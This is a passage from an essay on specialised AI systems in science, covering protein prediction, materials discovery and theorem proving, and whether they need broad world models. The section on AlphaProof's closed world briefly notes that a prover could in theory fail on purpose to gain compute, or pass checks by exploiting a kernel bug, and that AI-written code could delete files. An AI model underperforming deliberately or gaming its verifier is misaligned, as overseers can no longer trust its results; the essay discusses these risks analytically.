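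Other groups have since taken the lead. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of protein–drug binding. In the latest CASP round, in 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate structure.

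DeepMind has dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes CASP co-founder John Moult, who finds this unsurprising because the company had done what it set out to do. But many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how molecules will bind.

General-purpose models have begun to compete with AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave coding agents the CASP16 targets and barred them from using any other neural network. The best agent, which ran Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 for accuracy when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With database access, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close structural relative, but scored less than half as high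 on proteins without one.

General and specialised models are more closely matched in designing new proteins. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by OpenAI, reports a computational test of designs built around a required structural feature. An unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised system. In the laboratory, 10.9% of the proteins that GPT-6.2 helped to design bound to their targets, and specialised models still had to supply the sequences and filter the candidates. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%, but from a different experiment.

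Some of this skill may come from training on the same kind of data that specialised systems use. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Fable 5.2 predicts the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than any open protein model tested. For now, separation under competition therefore looks secure in predicting the structures of unfamiliar proteins, but less secure in protein design.

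### What AlphaFold lacks, and what people gave it

| Question | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Biologists posed it more than 50 years ago, and DeepMind decided to work on it |
| How is success checked? | By comparison with structures that laboratories have measured |
| What does the system model? | How amino-acid sequences correspond to folded shapes |
| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | None; it refines one structure for one protein |
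| What can it affect? | Only its output, a set of coordinates and confidence scores |
| What did people supply? | Measured structures, sequence databases, the error measure and a network design with geometry built in |

The fourth answer holds because AlphaFold doesn't predict what would follow from issuing one structure or another, so it isn't planning. Refining a structure over many layers looks a little like a search, but the intermediate structures are drafts of one answer. AlphaFold starts afresh with each protein and has no goal that lasts from one to the next. Its inputs are sequences and structures, which give it no information about the person who asked, the laboratory or the computer it runs on. The theorem that competent agents must contain world models doesn't apply to AlphaFold, because that theorem concerns systems that reach goals by acting.

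AlphaFold relied heavily on data and methods that people supplied. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that it built on decades of experimental work to determine protein structures. The developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, and one of the sequence databases they used contains 2.2 billion entries. When they removed that database and another large one, average accuracy at CASP14 fell by 6.1 points out of 100, and a few proteins lost more than 20. AlphaFold did produce some of its own training data, through a procedure that people designed. An early version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the final version learned partly from those predictions.

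Moult told Randolph that DeepMind picked protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. The problem had an agreed question, a large archive of answers and a regular blind test, a combination few scientific problems have. AlphaFold's success is therefore much weaker evidence about problems that nobody has yet put into this form, and putting them into it can be a large part of the science.

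### What kind of model has it learned?

AlphaFold might have learned something about the forces that fold proteins, or it might only match new sequences to familiar patterns. To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure (a "decoy") as a template, but withheld the alignment of related sequences that normally provides evolutionary evidence. If AlphaFold had learned only to use alignments, it should have been unable to tell good decoys from bad ones.

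AlphaFold was very good at telling accurate decoys from inaccurate ones. Across 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, a score based mainly on AlphaFold's confidence had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Rosetta, which uses a human-designed energy formula, reached 0.760. AlphaFold also ranked decoys better than every method entered for that task at CASP14, which used structures newer than AlphaFold's training data. However, without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold's own predictions for the 133 proteins were poor.

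Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function and uses evolutionary evidence to find the right region to search. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the true structure and need not equal the physical energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study of a protein with many binding partners, also reports evidence of a learned energy function but describes it as unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its low points, where stable structures lie.

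A function like that should fail on molecules unlike those in nature, and Masters and colleagues show that it often does. They changed every amino acid in the site where the protein CDK2 binds the small molecule ATP. They first substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that holds ATP in place, including the positive charges that attract its negative ones. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still put ATP in the site. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should have forced ATP out. Two of the systems left ATP entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

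All four systems had seen CDK2 with ATP in training, but the problem also appeared with the protein MEK1 and a drug-like molecule that were not in the training data. Three of the four placed the molecule almost correctly at first and barely moved it after the changes. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites in a set of 285 complexes. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, it kept the molecule in the same position whichever change they made.

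The systems showed some sensitivity to chemistry. When the researchers altered a sugar molecule step by step to weaken its binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket, though not far. Also, the expected answers in these tests come from chemical principles, not from measurements of the altered proteins. Even so, a system with a sound model of the forces involved would not leave a charged molecule in a pocket full of bulky, greasy rings.

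The evidence that AlphaFold learned an energy function is compatible with the evidence that it lacks physical understanding, because the decoy tests used real protein sequences, while Masters and colleagues used sequences that evolution would be unlikely to produce. A result from CASP may reflect the same weakness. Yuan and colleagues describe a viral protein that laboratory workers had shortened, which probably caused part of it to fold back on itself. Most predictions missed this change.

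### Predicting orbits without gravity

Nobody has a simple formula for protein folding to compare with what AlphaFold learned, but there is one for planetary motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The network predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

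Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

which gives the force F between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them. (G is a constant.) They trained the network further on examples of the forces, had it predict forces elsewhere, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the distance doesn't matter at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

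The test was somewhat harsh. The path of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. The network was given only positions, so it had little evidence about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because distances were clear from the data and the network still used them inconsistently.

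The same researchers found a clue to what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on the moves of Othello games and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal next moves, which suggests that the networks had kept only as much information about the board as their training task required.

A network can do better if its designers build in the right assumptions. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also links what a network learns to its built-in assumptions. AlphaFold 2 is an intermediate case, because its designers built in the geometry of three-dimensional space but left it to learn most of the chemistry, including how hydrogen bonds form.

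A model can therefore predict accurately without correctly representing even its own domain, as long as it is right about the cases people test. For AlphaFold, those are mostly proteins that exist in nature. This favours separation, because a system that does not need the true laws of its own domain certainly does not need a model of markets or rivals. But it also limits the system, because the learned patterns are least reliable for molecules unlike those in the archive, such as a protein whose binding site a chemist has redesigned. Predicting those cases correctly would take a better model of molecules, which still would not need to include anything about people or plans.

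### An instrument or a scientist?

One could accept all of this and still object that AlphaFold is an instrument, more like a microscope than a scientist. Jumper and colleagues hope it will become one of the "essential tools of modern biology". Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) says it has sped up molecular research but also raised questions about why people do science. The coordinates AlphaFold predicts only partly explain why a protein folds as it does.

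The objection is correct that AlphaFold is an instrument, which limits what it proves. AlphaFold has never chosen a disease to study or noticed that a result was strange. But it is still a substantial achievement. Determining one structure used to take skilled scientists months or years, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. Researchers have used them in work towards a malaria vaccine. If instruments can provide benefits this large, society has less need to build artificial scientists.

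A specialised model like AlphaFold still needs a user, but the user no longer has to be a person. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Claude did this mainly by running specialised models that protein designers already use, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to conduct such a project. Those models were still narrow, but Claude, a general-purpose model, decided which of them to run and which results to trust.

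## Materials discovery with GNoME and the A-Lab

AlphaFold's developers could check its predictions against protein shapes that had already been measured, but a newly predicted material has no measurements to check against because nobody has made it yet. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposes crystals that should be stable. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make crystals that a database lists only as predictions. Their developers published results on the same day in November 2023, and chemists soon disputed whether the results were new or useful, which had not been an issue for AlphaFold.

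### When a crystal counts as stable

A crystal is *stable* if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other substances with the same overall composition. Researchers usually estimate these energies with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method.

Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, and that making it from the pure elements releases 1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Its formation energy is then −1.0 eV per atom. A chemist now proposes A₃B. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of

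(2 × (−1.0) + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom.

If A₃B has a calculated energy of −0.4 eV, it lies 0.1 eV above this mixture and will tend to split into AB and A. If its energy is −0.6 eV, it is stable. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines that join the stable substances form the *convex hull*. A compound's *energy above the hull* is its vertical distance from those lines.

An A₃B at −0.4 eV per atom is unstable even though its formation energy is negative. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing formation energy with stability. Calculated stability also depends on which competing compounds are known. If someone discovers A₂B at −0.9, a mixture of A₂B and A with the same overall composition as A₃B averages −0.675 eV per atom. An A₃B at −0.6, which looked stable before, is now 0.075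 eV per atom above the hull.

### GNoME's search

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, built GNoME around a loop with four steps:

1. A program generates candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, sometimes at only some of the positions. It produced more than a billion of them.
2. A graph network, which treats atoms as points and links those that are close together, predicts each candidate's energy. Candidates well above the hull drop out.
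3. Density functional theory gives a more reliable energy for the ones that remain.
4. The results become training data for the next version of the network, and newly found stable crystals become starting points for more swaps.

The researchers repeated this loop six times. The share of the network's selected candidates that passed the quantum-mechanical check rose from under 6% to over 80%. For a version given only chemical formulas, the share rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with 1% in earlier work.

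GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the previous hull. Because many of them compete with each other, as A₂B and A₃B do, only 381,000 remained on the updated hull. Over about two years, all other research had raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000. GNoME is therefore domain-superhuman at finding crystals that the standard calculation rates as stable. But the 80% figure measures agreement with that calculation, and a crystal that the calculation rates as stable can still be impossible to make.

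Better evidence comes from 736 structures that match crystals other researchers made independently, which shows that GNoME can find real substances. But these are only about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted structures, and we can infer little from them about the rest, most of which nobody had tried to make.

### MatterGen's crystals to order

GNoME produces a long list of stable crystals, which people must then search for useful ones. Microsoft's MatterGen starts from a desired property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, scrambled the elements, atomic positions and repeating units of known crystals and trained a network to reverse the scrambling. The network can then turn random noise into a new crystal. Further training on labelled examples steers it towards crystals with a chosen property.

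In one test, the researchers wanted extremely stiff crystals, with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) above 400 gigapascals. MatterGen's labelled training examples included only two such crystals. Within a limit of 180 property calculations, MatterGen found 106, while a search through existing candidates found 40.

The laboratory test was much smaller. MatterGen generated 8,192 candidates for each of four stiffness targets, automatic filters cut the total to 75, and experts picked four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The researchers' best estimate of its bulk modulus was 169 GPa, against a target of 200 GPa.

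### How the A-Lab works

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the A-Lab a list of target compounds. All were on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it, and were expected to survive in open air, where the robots work.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes finds similar known materials and selects ingredients based on the ones used to make them, much as a chemist would. Another model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, and the pattern of peaks helps identify the substance. A neural network compares the pattern with those of known crystals and with a simulated pattern for the target, and another program refines the match.

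If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, an active-learning algorithm designs the next recipe. It is based on the assumptions that solids react two at a time and that a route will probably fail if an intermediate product leaves little energy to drive the last step. The algorithm records the reactions from each experiment, so it can skip recipes whose results are predictable from earlier ones. For the compound CaFe₂P₂O₉, the early recipes formed two phosphates as intermediates, which left only 0.008 eV per atom to drive the final step. The algorithm found a route that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

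Comparing routes in this way is planning, and choosing experiments for their expected yield gives the A-Lab a little agency, which AlphaFold and GNoME lack. However, by the corrected count, the borrowed recipes produced 30 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab made.

### The dispute over what was new

The 2023 paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data for those 41 and for two more that needed human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds with *compositional disorder*, meaning that different elements share the same set of positions at random.

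Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered over the same positions. In an ordered version, each element would have its own positions. Standard calculations can't place half an atom of each element at one position, so databases of predictions contain only ordered versions. A database may list an ordered crystal as undiscovered even though chemists have known the disordered one for decades.

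Heat makes the error more likely. If two elements mix at random in equal amounts, the mixing lowers the free energy by

k_B T ln 2

for each shared position, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. Even if only a quarter of the atoms sit on shared positions, the effect is 0.019 eV per atom, nearly twice the margin that the A-Lab's researchers allowed when choosing targets. The hull leaves this out because it describes crystals at absolute zero.

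An ordered crystal often produces extra X-ray peaks, and Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have made such a crystal must show that the order is real. They also criticise the A-Lab's analysis for failing to rule out known substances, or mixtures of them, that would explain the X-ray pattern equally well.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been mistakenly included in the training data, then manually analysed the remaining 40 reported successes. Four were inconclusive, which left 36 confirmed out of 57 targets. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

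The two sides were partly counting different things. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues ask whether the product differs from known substances. The correction withdraws the original claim of novelty, but the robotic laboratory still made more than two compounds a day without having a recipe for any of them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, likewise accepts the automated synthesis but limits the claims of novelty to what the correction supports.

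GNoME met similar criticism. Google had called its results "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of candidates that were new, credible and useful all at once.

Cheetham and Seshadri questioned whether the entries in the database of stable structures were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten at random and, for each, found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. They also found many entries that assign fixed positions to elements such as terbium and samarium, which are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. One proposed compound, TbSmF₃₀, contains so much fluorine that the crystal includes whole fluorine molecules. About 42,000 of the 384,870 entries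 contain highly radioactive elements, many of which are available only in tiny amounts.

Ten entries are a small sample, but symmetry data for the whole database suggest that the problem is widespread. The four most common symmetry types among the predictions all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they make up about 34% of entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it makes up about 1%. Artificial ordering would produce this difference, because it makes a crystal less symmetrical.

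Cheetham and Seshadri still consider the approach sound and expect that the database contains some striking compounds. Silicon Republic reports that a DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company stood by "all claims" in the paper. Merchant and colleagues had listed disorder and whether the crystals could be made among the open problems, but they also described the results as a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity.

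MatterGen's developers knew about this dispute and wrote software to match ordered crystals with disordered ones, but their one laboratory success had the same problem. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) shows that the oxide belongs to a known family of tantalum–chromium oxides and is nearly identical to a member reported in 1971, which was in the developers' reference data. Their analysis had also assumed that the atoms in the sample didn't vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorted the estimate of its composition. The 1971 compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, closer to the target of 200 GPa than that of the supposedly new one.

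### What the systems did and what people did

| Question | GNoME | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Its developers | Its researchers, who picked every target |
| How is success checked? | By a quantum-mechanical calculation of energy | By software that reads X-ray patterns, with a later check by people |
| What does the system model? | The energies of crystals | Similarities between materials, reactions between powders, and X-ray patterns |
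| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | None; it ranks candidates inside a loop that people designed | Ingredients and temperatures for one target, judged by the chain of reactions they should cause |
| What can it affect? | Its list of candidates and its next round of training data | Powders, furnaces and an X-ray machine |
| What did people supply? | About 69,000 known or calculated materials, rules for swapping elements, and the energy calculation | Targets, published recipes, calculated energies, supplies and repairs |

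GNoME and the A-Lab divide the work with people in much the same way. GNoME searches on a scale no group of chemists could match, and the A-Lab can run experiments day and night. People decided what to look for, and other people later worked out which results were new.

The A-Lab's failures also show the limits of its planning. Slow reactions stopped 11 of its 17 unsuccessful syntheses. Researchers made two more targets by regrinding some of those samples and heating them to higher temperatures. The algorithm couldn't have done this, because regrinding wasn't one of its options. Every attempt to make another target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced the common compound LaMnO₃. The researchers concluded that the database was probably wrong to rate LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, and that the target might not be stable. The A-Lab couldn't reassess whether its target was stable, and could only try recipes until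 it ran out.

### Whether this judgement needs general competence

Much of the critics' work was predicting which crystals could really form, and a better domain model may be enough for that. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. Only six formed the structure that at least one database rated most stable, and two more formed a different ordered structure with a slightly higher calculated energy. Three of these eight were new by a strict standard.

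Three simple filters would have narrowed the 34 compounds to 11 while keeping all eight that formed. The first is a small neural network that estimates from the chemical formula alone the chance that elements will share positions. The second checks that the compound lies below the hull in one particular database, and the third checks that its calculated vibrations don't make the structure unstable.

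Di Gianluca and colleagues drew these criteria from the same 34 results, so the filters still need a test on new compounds. The disorder network was also trained on substances already made, and it may do worse on unfamiliar chemistry. Even so, none of the three filters uses information about people, money or plans. An earlier experiment by another group, which Di Gianluca and colleagues describe, provides similar evidence. Chemists restricted their search to one well-understood family of compounds, and 15 of the 16 they attempted formed as predicted.

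Judging novelty takes a different kind of knowledge, because a compound is new only if nobody has reported it. Di Gianluca and colleagues used database labels to screen out known compounds, but a later literature search found papers on three of their eight successes. One compound was in the main archive of known crystals even though another database labelled it "theoretical". A 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth success without giving its structure. Finding such papers means reading widely and recognising a compound under an unfamiliar description. The team used Claude to help search the literature and run parts of the X-ray analysis, but people made the final interpretations. This work is broader than what a domain model of crystals does, but it still doesn't involve pursuing goals or dealing with rivals.

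The value of a material is harder to reduce to chemistry. Zeni and colleagues turned part of it into numbers when they asked MatterGen for magnets with a high magnetic density and a low supply-chain risk. The second requirement almost eliminated cobalt and gadolinium from the designs. But people decided that supply chains mattered and chose how to measure the risk. A practical magnet must also meet several requirements that the test left out. An AI needs only the chemistry if people set such goals, but to set them itself it would need to know about manufacturing, prices and politics, which is part of a world model.

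Newer laboratories are automating more of the experimental work, so choosing goals may become a larger share of the human work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes AlphaFlow, a system for chemistry in flowing liquids, in which the result of each stage affects what to do next. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) reports that mobile robots in chemistry laboratories can combine two kinds of measurement and choose the next step without human input. It adds that work on inorganic materials remains difficult to automate at scale, especially when the materials need high temperatures or several processing stages. Laboratory agents built on language models also propose their own experiments, which brings more general knowledge into the laboratory than the A-Lab had.

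## Theorem proving by specialised systems

A computer can check a formal proof completely, whereas chemists could argue for years about what the A-Lab had made. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two Google DeepMind systems built only to prove theorems, search through long chains of steps. They are therefore a good test of whether systems that plan deeply also have general strategic competence.

### Proofs that a computer can check

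*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out the strict definition of a proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement B on the list must either be an axiom or come after both some statement A and the statement "A implies B".

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics this strictly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a two-line example:

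```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and an assumption, h, that a = b. The goal is to prove b = a. The second line is the proof, which reverses h. Lean would reject `exact h` as the proof because h has the two sides the wrong way round.

Longer proofs usually consist of many *tactics*, commands that change what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, Lean displays "No goals", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains. A small program, the *kernel*, checks the resulting proof. Proofs can use theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library.

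The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. Such mistakes are harder to spot in advanced mathematics. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state it.

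Formal proofs can be checked automatically, and a system can practise on them almost without limit. A theorem prover needs only a statement to attempt, and the proof assistant's kernel checks each attempt without a laboratory or a human expert. By contrast, AlphaFold learned mainly from proteins with measured structures, and each of the A-Lab's recipes took hours in a furnace.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

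*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving as a game. The position consists of the known facts and remaining goals that Lean displays, and each move is a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

A prover needs many different statements to train on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. The researchers therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the final translator succeeded 60% of the time with a single attempt. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could also learn from proving or disproving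 a mistranslated statement.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It was first trained to predict text in a large collection of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Given a position in a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, the estimate counts only the part that needs the most tactics. If one part needs three and another needs five, the estimate is five. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems evenly.

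A tree search uses the network's suggestions to decide what to try. In simplified form, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c p √N / (n + 1).

Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic. The search has tried this tactic n times and has tried tactics from this position N times in total. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

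Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. A tactic with Q = 0.6, p = 0.5 and 60 tries scores 0.6 + 5/61, or about 0.68. A tactic with Q = 0.4, p = 0.2 and 5 tries scores 0.4 + 2/6, or about 0.73. The search tries the second tactic next, although it has a lower Q so far. When a proof has several parts, the search tends to work on the part that looks hardest.

In the main phase of training, a scheduling program gave AlphaProof statements to prove or disprove, favouring new ones and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. The network learned from every verified proof or disproof, and the system discarded failed attempts. This phase used the equivalent of 20 days of computing on 4,000 of Google's AI chips. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more searching.

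For the hardest problems, AlphaProof undergoes further training on the problem itself and hundreds of thousands of variants written by Gemini, such as simpler cases and generalisations. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of them with a long search, and training on variants raised the figure to 58.3%. The success rate was about 76% in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

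### AlphaGeometry and the 2024 Olympiad

Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state Olympiad geometry problems, so Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry for those. It pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction program, which applies fixed rules to the known facts until it can deduce nothing new. The program can't add points to the diagram, which many proofs require. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which makes two matching triangles. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that whenever the program has deduced everything it can, the language model proposes extra points and the program continues from there.

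The original version of AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a language model trained only on computer-generated examples and solved 25 of 30 Olympiad-level problems. However, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 21 of the 30 with older symbolic methods and no learned model. Much of Olympiad geometry can evidently be solved by systematic calculation, so success there is weak evidence of broad reasoning.

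Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, a better result than an average gold medallist's. Six of the eight failures were problems that its formal language couldn't express, such as those in three dimensions.

The two systems together scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 IMO problems, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

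Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved. Experts also translated the problems into formal language by hand, and couldn't translate one of the combinatorics problems within the first day. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied 500 guesses and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones. Since 58 school students scored higher, AlphaProof was not domain-superhuman.

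### Deep planning in a closed world

AlphaProof plans in much the same way as AlphaZero does in chess or Go, but it has no opponent. Hubert and colleagues compare its task to a "single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". AlphaProof can return to any earlier position and try something else, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then deal with the reply.

The positions contain only mathematics, the tactics can't buy computers or persuade anyone, and the score depends only on the proof. The scheduling program gives AlphaProof more computing time on statements it has failed to solve, so it could in theory gain resources by failing deliberately. But training can't reinforce this, because the network learns only from successful attempts. AlphaProof is close to the "shallow" prover that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2021, and it shows that a system can plan deeply without learning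 to deal with people or acquire resources.

| Question | AlphaProof | AlphaGeometry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People, although a program scheduled the practice | People |
| How is success checked? | Lean's kernel checks the proof | A symbolic program derives each step by fixed rules |
| What does the system model? | Which tactics will help, and how many more a proof needs | Which extra points will help |
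| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | Tactics, up to a complete proof | Extra points, each judged by what follows from it |
| What can it affect? | The proof and its own training data | The diagram and the list of deduced facts |
| What did people supply? | About 1 million problems, Mathlib, a general-purpose model to translate and vary problems, and the 2024 translations | A formal language, deduction rules, a method for generating practice problems, and the 2024 translation |

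This closed world has some gaps. Lean is a programming language, so AI-written Lean code could in theory delete a user's files. Xena therefore isolated Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before trying to compile it. Training also rewards any proof that the kernel accepts, including a false one that exploits a bug. Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee of correctness. Hubert and colleagues rechecked every proof with the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it used only the usual axioms. This is a good safeguard, but it relies on the kernel being sound.

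AlphaProof's network may also have learned some facts about the outside world from the text it was trained on early. The original AlphaGeometry is a clearer example of a narrow system, because its language model was trained only on artificial geometry data. AlphaProof also supports Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that a generalist could write training data for a narrow system, because Gemini translated or wrote most of AlphaProof's practice problems.

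### Whether harder mathematics stays inside

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that research also involves choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, and communicating results. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that Olympiad problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research keeps adding new ones. These other parts of the job might require knowledge from outside formal mathematics.

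Inventing new mathematical concepts need not require general strategic competence. Definitions are written in Lean code, just as proofs are, and developers could reward a system for definitions that make many proofs shorter. Some provers already do something similar on a small scale. DreamProver, for example, collects lemmas that it can reuse on other problems, though this falls far short of developing a new theory.

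*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, struggled with this. The system combines Gemini with Lean and can call on AlphaProof. It solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. When it failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a lemma that restated the problem. General-purpose models have since gone much further, most famously on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but we can't tell from those results whether a specialised system could do the same.

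Proposing a conjecture doesn't take much knowledge of the world either. A program called Graffiti generated a conjecture about networks in 1996, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it about 30 years later. Deciding which conjectures matter is harder. AlphaProof's scheduling program measured the "interestingness" of problems, but the measure mostly identified problems that were neither too easy nor too hard to be useful practice. A mathematician would also consider whether a result would connect two fields or help colleagues with their own problems.

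Sometimes a system needs people to tell it what the problem is. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green in which certain functions take real values. Green then explained that he had intended them to take complex values, which no search in Lean could have revealed. The researchers found a possible counterexample to the complex version numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

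Explaining a proof requires some idea of what the reader knows. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved an open Erdős problem in January 2026 with a proof in Lean, so *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) had to put the argument into a form that mathematicians could read. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar gap in First Proof, a test in which experts judge AI solutions to unpublished research problems. The best system passed on correctness for nine of the ten problems but earned full marks for exposition on only four.

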